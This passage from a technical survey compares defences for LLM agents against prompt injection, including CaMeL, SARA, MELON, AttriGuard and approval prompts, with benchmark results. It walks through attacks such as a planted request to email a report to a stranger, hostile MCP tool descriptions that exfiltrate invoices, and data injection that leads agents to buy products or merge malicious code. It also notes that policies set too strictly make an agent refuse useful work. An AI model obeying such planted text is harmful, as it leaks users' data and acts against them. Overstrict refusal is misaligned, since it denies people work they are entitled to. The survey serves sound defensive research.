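In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. If the model had always chosen exactly the right tools, every successful attack would have come from these cases, and attacks would have succeeded in about 44% of them, close to the lower of the two rates without a defence. This estimate is rough because the model may sometimes keep tools it doesn't need, but it suggests that the filter gives little protection when the tools an attack needs are available.

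The quarterly report example belongs in this group. The agent needs to search for a file, open it and send an email, so the filter removes only tools such as those for deleting and sharing files. The attacker's extra email uses the same tool as the email to Alice, so the filter lets both through. An attacker who knows about the filter can choose goals like this one, whereas AgentDojo fixes the attacker's goals in advance.

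The filter also fails when the result of one call determines which tools the agent needs next. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a delayed injection could bypass it if a later task in the same conversation gives the agent the tool the attack needs.

### Fixing the calls as well as the tools

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request alone, and the harness runs only those calls. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the plan unchanged once execution begins. It also describes a system that checks the plan against fixed security rules before running any of it.

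Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan has one call to read the calendar and one to send an email, with the boss's address filled in and the body left blank. An attacker who has written a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but can change the email's body.

For the quarterly report, the plan would contain a search, a call to open the file and one email to Alice. The request for a second copy would have no effect because the plan has no second email. But if the agent had to look up Alice's address in a shared document, an attacker who could edit that document could replace the address.

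Security researchers distinguish between a program's control flow, which is the order of its steps, and its data flow, which is how values pass between them. A fixed plan protects the control flow, but an attacker can still influence the data.

### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes values between them. A request to summarize the latest email would work as follows:

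1. The privileged model asks for the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1, and the controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model asks to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

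The privileged model sees only the names VAR1 and VAR2, so an instruction in the email never reaches it. Willison lets it see an answer directly only if software can verify that answer, such as a category from a fixed list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a similar idea to an agent that collects invoices. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but instructions in it can't reach the model that writes the email.

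Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model would undo the protection. It also doesn't help if a user copies an attacker's text into the request.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another gap, which Willison (2025) discusses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, so if an attacker has edited them, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send the document there, even though it never read the injection.

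*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a similar leak. Because the plan is fixed, an injection can't add a call and can only change the quarantined model's answer. If the plan sends that answer to someone, the injection can make the model copy private notes into it.

### CaMeL

The Google DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to close this gap and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". In CaMeL, a capability is a label on a piece of data that restricts where the data may go, whereas in computer security the word usually means a permission attached to a particular object.

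CaMeL keeps the two models. The privileged model converts the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, which for the quarterly report might look like this:

```
files  = search_files("quarterly report")
report = ask_quarantined("Which is the latest?", files, FileID)
alice  = look_up_contact("Alice")
send_email(to=alice, attachment=report)
```

A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. In the program's second line, it gives the search results to the quarantined model, which must return a value in a stated format, here a file identifier. The interpreter stores that value under the name "report" without showing it to the privileged model.

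Each value has a label that records where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The interpreter also tracks which values it derived from which others, so it treats "report" as untrusted because "report" came from "files". Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

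Suppose an attacker has put an instruction in a file name to send a copy of the report to an outside address. The privileged model never reads the file name, and the program sends only one email. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a different file identifier. If it returns the identifier of a salary list, a policy can check whether Alice is allowed to read that list and deny the call if she isn't.

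The label on Bob's address would show that it came from the meeting notes. A policy could then deny the call or have the harness ask the user to confirm the address, without relying on a model to recognize the attack.

The attacker can still cause some harm. An instruction in the search results might make the agent send Alice last year's report or another file she is allowed to read. Debenedetti and colleagues noted in 2024 that isolating the planner doesn't help when an injection is meant only to alter a result. They give the example of a hotel listing written to make the model always recommend that hotel.

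Labels can also miss information that leaks through the program's choices. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the program sends the quarantined model a question and branches on the answer. An injection can make that answer depend on private notes. If the two branches make different calls, anyone who can see which call ran learns something about the notes, even though neither call contains them. To prevent this, the labels have to cover the data that determined the branch as well as the data in the call.

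#### Results and costs

The CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports more cautiously that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while maintaining comparable task performance. This is strong evidence that CaMeL prevents unauthorized tool calls, which are mainly what AgentDojo tests for, but weaker evidence that it stops attacks that only alter an answer. The test also isn't fully independent, since Debenedetti was the lead author of both AgentDojo and CaMeL.

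Willison considered CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. He also noted that it can improve privacy. Extracting a value is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, and the privileged model's provider never receives the user's files.

The main drawback is that somebody has to write and update the policies. If the policies are too strict, the agent refuses useful work or keeps asking for approval, and users may start to approve everything. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still has trouble thinking through such policies.

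#### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do an hour of work before the last step turns out to be forbidden. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the points the program can reach and the possible steps between them. Software called a model checker then searches every path for rule violations.

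CaMeLoT ranks the origins of data from most to least trusted:

trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model

A value made from several others takes the least trusted of their ranks. One of the rules for a payment tool is:

AG(send_money ⇒ not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted))

"AG" means the rule must hold at every point on every path, and "tainted" means the value came from an untrusted source. If the program breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the program. Replanning at this stage is fairly safe because the agent hasn't read any outside text yet.

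CaMeLoT can also check requirements that no single call could violate, such as that the agent eventually closes every incident ticket it opens. Its map of the program includes some paths the program would never take, particularly around loops, so it may reject safe programs. The payment rule above would also stop an agent from paying an invoice, even at the user's request, if the amount came from the invoice itself.

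### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

A plan made before reading can't include steps the agent has yet to discover, such as the commands in a downloaded project's setup guide. The plan could include a step to follow the guide, but then the guide's author chooses the tool calls. Fixing a bug poses a similar problem, because each test result determines what to try next.

Builders can write branches into the program for situations they expect, or have the agent stop and ask the user when the plan doesn't cover a situation. The agent could also make a new plan after reading the guide, but then the guide's text could again influence which tools the agent calls, unless the planner receives only values that software has verified.

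Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss of flexibility. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so they designed their patterns to prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. They apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent. An email and calendar assistant can use plan-then-execute, two models or a program, but for a software engineering agent they list only the two-model pattern.

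### Using a plan as a reference

PlanGuard tries to keep some of this flexibility by letting the agent work in its normal loop and comparing its calls with a separate plan. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, give an isolated planner only the user's request *I* and the tool definitions *T*. The planner produces a reference set of the calls it expects:

S_ref = P(*I*, *T*)

The agent itself reads outside text as usual. When it proposes a call, PlanGuard handles the call in one of three ways:

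- If the reference set contains an identical call, the new call runs.
- If the reference set doesn't contain the tool at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the set contains the tool but with different arguments, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless.

Exact matching alone would block too much. The planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent as "lastweek", for example.

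Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for both the agent and PlanGuard's models. They told the agent to execute any command it found in a tool result, so that the model's own resistance to attacks wouldn't hide PlanGuard's effect. False alarms in the table are harmless actions that PlanGuard blocked.

| Defence | Attack success, direct harm | Attack success, data theft | False alarms, direct harm | False alarms, data theft |
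|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 56.90% | 88.67% | – | – |
| Exact matching only | 0% | 0% | 27.00% | 38.01% |
| PlanGuard | 0% | 0% | 0.97% | 3.28% |

The zeros are impressive for an agent told to obey injections, but the benchmark suits this defence. InjecAgent uses 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so most attacks probably required a tool outside the reference set. Its tasks are also short. In a longer task, the agent might legitimately need a tool that the planner didn't include, and PlanGuard would block it.

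The quarterly report would be a harder test for PlanGuard. The reference set contains the email tool, so PlanGuard would leave the decision about emailing the stranger to the language model. That model receives the call's arguments and the agent's stated reasoning, and the attacker's text may have influenced both.

Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would struggle to fool this model, because the agent would have to copy a second injection exactly into an argument, and tools often reject unexpected text in fields for dates or amounts. But an email body has no such restriction, and they report no test with adaptive attacks.

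Gong and Deng also acknowledge that the planner can't verify details missing from its input. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill contained in an email, the planner can predict that a payment will be needed, but not its amount or recipient. These details need a separate check when the agent proposes the payment.

### When the tool descriptions are hostile

These planners generally treat tool descriptions as trusted input. A tool filter and PlanGuard's planner both read the descriptions before making any decision, so a hostile MCP server can use them to influence the plan before the agent opens any documents.

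Microsoft's incident response team describes how this could happen in a finance department. The department's agent uses an outside MCP server to check suppliers' bank details. The person responsible for the service has approved the server, but nobody has done a separate security review. The attack then takes four steps:

1. A developer updates the server. The tool keeps its name and the summary that users see, but its full description now tells the agent to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each request.
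2. The agent receives the new description automatically, and nobody has to approve the change.
3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends them with its request.
4. The server records the invoices for the attacker and returns a believable answer.

Microsoft says that Invariant Labs first disclosed this technique in April 2025 and that it has appeared against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but doesn't identify any victims. A fixed plan wouldn't help if the planner had read the altered description, because the plan could include sending the invoices to the server. CaMeL's labels might still stop the request if they didn't list the server as a permitted reader of the invoices.

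A hostile tool description may contain no suspicious instruction. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) built malicious tools that are described as helping with other tools. For example, a YouTube search tool needs its input as a comma-separated list, and a malicious tool is described as preparing that list. The agent calls it just before each search, which lets the malicious tool's owner record or replace the user's query.

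Li and colleagues automated this attack and tried it on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. For 75% of the tools, they got an agent to run a malicious tool directly before or after the real one in at least one of five attempts.

They then tested several defences on ten of the vulnerable tools. With a tool filter, agents still ran the malicious tool before the real one in 67% of attempts, compared with 78% without the filter. When the malicious tool was meant to run after the real one, the figures were 57% with the filter and 73% without. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a filter that chooses tools by their descriptions will tend to keep one that sounds useful.

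Two research systems with isolated planners also failed. IsolateGPT's planner reads the tool descriptions. Li and colleagues added a tool described as calculating tax and tips on ride-service fares, and in all ten trials the planner placed it right after the real fare tool.

ACE can still be led to choose a malicious tool, although it seems better protected because it writes an abstract plan before it looks at the available tools. It matches each step of the plan to a tool by comparing descriptions. When Li and colleagues gave a malicious tool a description closer to the plan's wording than the legitimate tool's, ACE always chose the malicious one.

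#### Review and version pinning

Microsoft recommends that companies keep an inventory of approved MCP publishers and name an owner for every outside server. It also recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as carefully as changes to the agent's own instructions, since the model reads both. Microsoft sells products for several of these controls, but companies can follow the recommendations without them.

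Version pinning can ensure that nobody skips the review. When a reviewer approves a tool, the harness stores its exact name, description and argument format. At each later connection, the harness compares these with what the server sends. If anything has changed, it disables the tool until someone approves the new version. In the finance example, this would have stopped the attack when the new description arrived.

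If the tool runs on the user's own computer, the builder can pin the whole package, including its code. Pinning is less reliable when the package loads its description from a server while it runs, which Li and colleagues show is possible. The harness then needs to check the text that reaches the model as well as the package version.

Pinning also can't control what an outside server does with the data it receives. The server in the finance example could keep its original description and start recording every request. A reviewer might also approve the YouTube helper, because it does prepare the list as described. The remaining protection is to limit what each tool receives. If the harness lets the agent send only a supplier's name and account number to the bank-checking server, a hostile server can't obtain the unpaid invoices through that tool.

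## Checking each tool call against what the user asked

A check that runs when the agent proposes a call can use information the agent has found by then, such as the amount on a bill, which a plan written in advance can't include. But the check needs a way to tell useful information from new instructions.

The rule is that an observation may supply a value for an action the user authorized, but may not add an action, a recipient or an amount. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* bases this on a distinction between action induction, which is an observation's part in causing the agent to propose a call, and execution authorization, which is permission for the call to run. For a call *c* and an observation *O*:

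Induced(*c*, *O*) does not imply Permitted(*c*)

Nor does it imply that the call is forbidden, since observations help to produce both emails in the quarterly report example.

Open-ended tasks make the distinction necessary because users can usually state their goal and the effects they accept, but not every step. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark of shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, contains many requests where the agent learns its next step only from a tool's response or a third party's message. A check that treated every reaction to outside text as an attack would prevent the agent from completing these requests.

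### How SARA decides

SARA, short for "Separating Action Induction from Runtime Authorization", is the mechanism that the paper proposes. It runs between the agent and its tools. The agent still reads every observation in full and makes its own plans, while SARA does the following:

1. It converts the user's request into a contract. Each entry gives a type of effect the user permits, the operation, the objects or recipients it may involve, and any arguments the user stated outright. The contract doesn't list the calls the agent will make.
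2. After each tool result, a language model called the Action Probe reads the result without seeing the user's request. It reports whether the text urges an action that the agent's tools could perform.
3. If the text does, SARA records the tool and the argument values that the text proposed. It keeps this record until the task ends.
4. From then on, SARA reviews every proposed call that has side effects. It reviews a call that only reads data if the Probe's record includes the same tool and the user's request doesn't settle the arguments.
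5. SARA runs the calls that pass and returns the others to the agent with a reason, so that the agent can try something else. Calls that ran successfully go into a history that can support later ones.

The Probe records values that appear in requests, whether or not the requests are malicious. An email address in a contact list is ordinary data, but if the same address appears in a request to forward a report, the Probe records it as a value for the email tool's recipient. A colleague's polite request for the minutes would produce a record too. A record only means that later calls need a closer look.

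In the full review, a call has to pass three tests:

Allowed(*c*) = Goal(*c*) and Chain(*c*) and Arguments(*c*)

The goal test compares the operation, its target and its scope with the contract. The chain test checks whether the objects the call depends on came from earlier successful calls that served the task. The argument test checks each value separately. A value passes if the user's request or the contract determines it, if the history of successful calls establishes it, or if it is a harmless default. Any other value is unsupported, and one unsupported value is enough to reject the call.

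The agent's history can support a value in a tool call only within limits. Once an observation has included a request to take some action, the result of any read that skipped the full review counts only as data. It can fill in a detail of the task, but it can't by itself establish a new recipient, permission or amount.

### The quarterly report, decided

The paper introduces the problem with the quarterly report but doesn't work the example through. Its rules appear to lead to the following verdicts.

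The contract permits the agent to email the quarterly report to Alice. The agent searches the shared drive and gets the report's identifier. Suppose the search results contain no text urging an action. The agent then opens the report, where the Probe finds the request for a second copy and records the stranger's address as a proposed recipient. The agent looks up Alice's address in the user's contacts, then proposes one email to Alice and one to the stranger.

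| Test | Email to Alice | Email to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user asked for this email | The user named no other recipient |
| Chain | The search for the report succeeded and served the task | The same search |
| Attachment | The identifier came from the search | The same identifier |
| Recipient | The contact lookup supplied the address of a person the user named | Only the planted request supplied the address |
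| Verdict | Runs | Rejected |

The stranger's email fails the checks on its goal and its recipient. The attachment passes in either case, so checking only the file would have allowed both.

An attacker might try to make the stranger's address look established by getting the agent to search the inbox for it before sending the email. If the results repeat the address, it has appeared in the output of a successful call, which would normally help justify using it. Under SARA's "No-History-Promotion" rule, if outside text first proposed a value as part of an action, later appearances of that value can't authorise its use. The user still can, so the second email would pass if the original request had included the stranger's address.

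This rule might also let an attacker stop the user's own task. If a planted request in the search results named the report's identifier as the file to send, the history might no longer support the attachment on Alice's email.

A more serious weakness is that SARA starts its full review only after the Probe finds text that urges an action. This saves work on harmless tasks, but if the Probe misses an injection, the resulting call may run without any review.

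### What each part contributes

The paper measures each part's effect by removing it and repeating the tests, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Its version of AgentDojo has 92 ordinary tasks and 3,528 attack cases, made up of 882 combinations of task and attack with four wordings each. Without a defence, 15.79% of the attacks succeeded.

| Version of SARA | Benign utility, AgentDojo | Utility under attack, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn |
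|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 66.67% | 63.44% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| No tracking of where actions came from | 67.39% | 62.05% | 3.37% | 3.02% |
| No argument test | 69.20% | 64.54% | 2.49% | 2.73% |
| No history of successful calls | 68.12% | 53.49% | 0.00% | 0.12% |
| Repetition can create permission | 67.75% | 64.80% | 0.65% | 0.75% |

A rate of 0.06% is 2 of the 3,528 cases. Without origin tracking, about 119 attacks succeeded, even though SARA still checked every call with side effects against the contract and the history. The language model that makes these checks apparently accepts some calls that it would reject if its input showed that they originated in outside text.

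Removing the argument test let through about 88 attacks. These calls could fit the general task and use legitimate earlier results but still have the wrong recipient or object. Removing the test also raised benign utility by about 2.5 percentage points, so the test blocks some calls that users need.

The history gives SARA grounds to accept values that the agent legitimately found, such as a file identifier. Without it, SARA stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but utility under attack fell by about 10 points there and 13 on AgentDyn.

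Even with the complete version of SARA, agents complete fewer ordinary tasks. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 72.46% to 66.67% on AgentDojo and from 65.01% to 56.03% on AgentDyn. Two open models had larger drops on AgentDyn, with Llama 3.3 70B falling from 51.54% to 38.30% and Qwen3-32B from 56.03% to 43.97%. When SARA rejects a call, the agent has to find another way to finish the task, and some models do this badly.

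### Cost and limits

SARA roughly doubles the amount of text models process. With GPT-4o-mini, an average attack case on AgentDojo used 25,860 input tokens, compared with 13,540 for the agent alone. On AgentDyn, the figures were 43,610 and 19,740, a 2.2-fold increase. Part of the increase comes from SARA's own model calls, which averaged 2.4 per case on AgentDojo and 4.9 on AgentDyn. The rest comes from the agent having to plan again after a rejection.

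These model calls are also SARA's main weakness. Its three-part test depends on a language model to interpret the request, recognize urged actions and decide whether an argument has support. According to the paper, these judgements can be wrong in either direction, and SARA offers no formal guarantee. The paper also advises against asking a model whether an observation is malicious, because the observation can manipulate the model that reads it, but SARA's own Probe reads the same text. The Probe answers a narrower question without seeing the user's task, which may make it harder to mislead, but the tests used four fixed wordings and no attacks designed against SARA.

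SARA also assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are sound, so a builder would still need to review and pin the descriptions. It doesn't defend against false information in a field the agent legitimately uses, such as a forged account number on a bill.

### Asking what caused the call

Other researchers try to detect attacks by changing part of the agent's input and checking whether the model still proposes the same tool call. They don't need to work out first what the user authorized.

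Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reason in *MELON* that once an injection has taken over an agent, its next call depends mostly on the retrieved text, not the user's request. At each step, MELON therefore does a second, "masked" run of the model with the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the agent's actual call closely resembles a call from the masked run, MELON treats it as an attack and stops the agent. It also compares the call with those from earlier masked runs, because an agent may finish some of the user's work before it starts on the attacker's.

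For the quarterly report, the masked run would probably propose the email to the stranger but not the one to Alice, whom the report doesn't mention. MELON would therefore catch the attack, but it ends the whole task when it finds a match, so Alice might not get her copy.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced attack success from 51.03% to 0.95% against the strongest of four attack wordings, but it also reduced utility under attack from 54.05% to 32.91%. MELON needs about twice as many model calls as an undefended agent.

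MELON's full title calls it a "provable" defence. The proof concerns a version that averages the results of *n* masked runs, each with a different neutral request. If attacks have an average similarity score μ above the alarm threshold θ, then:

P(missed attack) ≤ exp(−2*n*(μ − θ)²)

The chance of a miss shrinks quickly as *n* grows if the runs make independent errors, but every run receives the same text from the attacker. An attacker who finds wording that works only when the user's real request is present could lower μ below θ, and the bound would no longer apply.

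#### Weakening the outside text

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text instead. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, define an observation's control effect on a call as the change in the call's log-probability when the text can still inform the model but no longer steer it:

Control effect(*c*) = log P(*c* | original text) − log P(*c* | weakened text)

Providers of closed models don't generally reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by running the step again. A language model first rewrites the observations. It turns structured data that resembles a tool call into ordinary sentences, and commands into reports of what the text says. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send the report. The strictest setting also weakens claims that one thing requires another.

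AttriGuard keeps the agent's past actions the same in the second run so that small differences in planning don't add up. A proposed call passes if the second run produces the same call. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, another model decides whether the call fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks a call that fails and tells the agent to continue, so in the quarterly report example it could block the email to the stranger and still let the agent send the one to Alice.

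With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, 12.17% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard changed only the structured data, but none did when it also rewrote commands as reports. This fits the earlier finding by Ye and colleagues that models are more likely to follow text that sounds like it came from a user. Running the agent only on the rewritten text also stopped every attack, but benign utility fell from 70.59% to 61.76%, because rewriting can damage details that the agent needs.

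AttriGuard stopped all the fixed attacks that He and colleagues tried on AgentDojo with four models, but it used about twice as many tokens and took about three times as long as an undefended agent. The researchers then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. Both AttriGuard and MELON, another defence, had stopped the fixed attacks in these cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the automated attacker succeeded in 82.0% of cases against MELON and 6.6% against AttriGuard. AttriGuard's designers ran this comparison, and 6.6% is only four cases, but the MELON result shows how much its protection depended on attacks being worded in familiar ways.

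#### Measuring the influence of each source

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, aim to avoid the cost of cleaning every observation. CausalArmor acts only when the agent proposes a privileged call, such as one that sends or writes something. It then measures how much each part of the input contributed. For a part *X*, such as the user's request or one tool result:

Influence(*X*) = [log P(*c* | whole input) − log P(*c* | input without *X*)] / length of *c*

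If a tool result has more influence than the user's request, CausalArmor removes the instructions from that result and lets the agent choose again. It also hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the result, because that reasoning may repeat the attacker's instructions. In tests on AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 0.29% with this step and 1.75% without it.

A smaller open model takes the measurements because the agent's own model may not expose its probabilities. Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor in DoomArena, where an attacking model reads the conversation and changes a shop's product catalogue in response. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, attack success fell from 88.87% to 3.65%. Benign utility fell by less than three points, and ordinary tasks took 38% longer.

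A source can strongly influence a tool call without containing an instruction, because the agent may need to copy a value from it. Without the search result, the model couldn't produce the report's identifier, so even the email to Alice would become much less likely. CausalArmor might therefore flag the search result by mistake, though this would do little harm if the cleaning left the identifier intact. An attacker could also spread an instruction over several documents so that none has much influence alone, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

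### When an observation causes an authorized call

Retrieved text may cause a tool call that the user authorized. For example, MELON wrongly stopped GPT-4o in 9 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a web page.

Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are genuine security risks, since the agent carries out instructions that nobody has checked. That is a reasonable warning, but it changes what MELON is supposed to detect. The user did authorize the agent to use the list, and the alarm goes off whether or not an attacker has edited the list, so the user can't tell from the alarm whether there has been an attack.

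Like SARA, AttriGuard excludes complete delegation of this kind. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a list, anyone who can edit the list can add a task without disguising it. He et al. removed 4 of AgentDojo's user tasks and 62 of its attack cases from their tests because they involved such delegation or an attack that needed no tool, so their perfect scores don't cover those tasks and cases.

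Partial delegation is harder to exclude, because so many ordinary requests involve it. In an example from He et al., a user asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's language can legitimately determine which of them receives the email, but nothing on the page can authorize sending it to Carol. A contract can express this by permitting only Alice and Bob as recipients. A causal test has to weaken the page's commands while preserving its language, since that determines the recipient.

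Causal tests can also pass calls that nobody authorized. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, and the agent decided that looking would help with its task. The agent still made the call after AttriGuard weakened the commands in the text, because it contained almost none.

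Still, causal tests have an advantage when the request is vague, because they don't need a complete account of what it permits, which SARA has to infer. In most of the benchmark attacks, outside text caused a call that the user also hadn't authorized, so the two approaches usually give the same answer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine them in *AgentSentry*. They note that the same proposed email may continue the user's task or follow an instruction in a document. Their system reruns the step with cleaned outside text to see whether the proposal depends on that text, then revises the action and checks that its effects are authorized before running it. They report no successful attacks in their AgentDojo tests and false alarms in 2.06% to 5.15% of ordinary tasks.

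The bill in an email shows why separating induction from authorization doesn't settle every case. Even an honest bill contains an instruction to pay a certain amount to a certain account. SARA's Probe would probably record the amount and account as part of an action that outside text induced, and rereading the bill couldn't authorize the payment. The payment could run only if the contract covered it, perhaps because the user's request meant "pay whatever this bill asks". SARA blocks a payment the user wants if the model interprets the request narrowly, but a broad interpretation may allow a false amount as well as the correct one.

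### Labels and fixed rules

Information-flow control relies less on a model's judgement because software labels data and applies fixed rules based on the labels, as CaMeL does for the values in its programs. Integrity labels record whether data came from a trusted source, and secrecy labels record who may receive it. Following these labels through a computation is called taint tracking.

In the quarterly report example, a rule might require every recipient's address to come from a trusted source. The stranger's address came from a file that other people can edit, so the rule would block the second email. A secrecy rule could also block it if the stranger wasn't allowed to read the report. Neither rule depends on how the attacker worded the request, whether a model recognizes the attack, or how much the text influenced the model.

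A language model mixes its inputs, so after the agent has read the report, any part of it could affect what the agent writes next. A cautious system therefore has to label all the agent's later output as untrusted. The email to Alice would then break the rule too, even though her address came from the user's own contacts.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) addresses this with FIDES, a system that combines taint tracking with selectively hiding information. If the planning model never sees an untrusted text, that text can't affect the label on what the model writes. According to the paper, taint tracking can enforce explicit secrecy and integrity policies, and FIDES completes a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely with a modest loss of utility compared with undefended systems. "Explicit" covers only data that passes directly into a call, so the choice of call can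 still leak information, as with CaMeL's labels.

A fixed rule produces the same result every time, which makes it easier to inspect than SARA's judgements and harder for an attacker to manipulate. But it shares the drawbacks of CaMeL's policies. For example, a strict rule on payment amounts also blocks a genuine bill. Systems of this kind therefore often let someone with authority approve a particular value despite its label. When an agent is paying a bill for one person, the user is the obvious choice.

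## Asking the user before the tool runs

A user who gets a bill usually knows whether she owes the money, but an agent often can't tell from the bill itself. An approval prompt lets the harness use her knowledge by holding the proposed tool call, showing it to her and running it only if she agrees. This works only if the prompt contains the information she needs to decide and she reads it.

### Which calls should wait

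The harness should ask the user before making calls that are hard to undo, send something outside, cost money or change permissions. Permission changes are easy to overlook because sharing a folder or adding an approval rule may do no harm until a later call uses it. Searching files or editing a draft can usually go ahead without asking.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions run automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system with a similar scheme. Its agents can read freely and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. By default, they must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory and before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

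Exceptions to the confirmation rule need care. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how the code editor VS Code skipped confirmation when its agent fetched pages from trusted sites. The address check was flawed, so an outside site could pass as trusted, and the agent sent a login token there without asking the user. VS Code now asks for confirmation before fetching a new address.

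### What the prompt has to show

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line, and some show no details. A user can learn very little even from an accurate command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 incident reports that the paper analysed.

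Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* tells users to review the tool inputs as well as the agent's explanation, and to check where an external action is directed and what it will do. The confirmation prompt should also show where each argument came from. The table compares two prompts for the second email in the quarterly report example, which is addressed to the stranger.

| | Useless prompt | Useful prompt |
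|---|---|---|
| Action | "Finish sending the quarterly report?" | Send an email |
| Recipient | Not shown | The full outside address, found only in the text of the report |
| Attachment | Not shown | The file's name and location, found by searching the shared drive |
| Effect | Not shown | A copy leaves the company and can't be recalled |

The harness has to fill in the approval prompt from its own records, because if the model writes the explanation, a planted instruction can influence both the call and what the user reads about it. Software that checks individual arguments, such as CaMeL, already records some of the necessary information about where they came from. Only tests with users would show how much this helps in practice.

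### Agent data injection

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters where a tool call's arguments come from. In agent data injection, planted text passes for data the agent trusts, such as the name of a comment's author or the identifier of a button. The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with false information.

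The researchers demonstrated one attack on three browser agents (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) and two attacks on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI). The prompt in the first row comes from Claude in Chrome, and the other prompts come from Claude Code.

| User's request | What the model got wrong | What the agent did | What the approval prompt showed |
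|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the product reviews | It took a purchase button for a "Read More" button | Clicked to buy the product | That Claude wanted to click on the site |
| Apply the maintainer's fix | It took a stranger's text for a maintainer's comment | Installed the attacker's package | The command, described as the maintainer's suggestion |
| Review a code change and merge it if it looks good | It took planted text for the code it was meant to review | Merged malicious code | The merge command and the number of the request |

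A careful user could have approved all three, because the first prompt left out the button, the second gave a false reason for a real command, and the third left out the code. Ordinary software could have supplied some of these facts. The browser agent's software maps each identifier to a button, so it could have displayed "Buy Now". GitHub records who wrote each comment, and the harness logs which tools ran.

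Choi and colleagues first tested six models without an agent, asking questions such as who wrote the first comment. Across 157 test cases, the models returned the planted data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on structured records and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web pages. The models were versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, so newer models may do better.

They then adapted AgentDojo, using 96 of its user tasks, 935 ordinary injections and 108 new data attacks. With GPT-5.2 as the agent and no added defence, ordinary injections succeeded in 0.2% of cases and data attacks in 49.1%. The table shows how some defences changed the success rate of data attacks.

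| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded | Benign utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent (rules for tools and arguments) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict data tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

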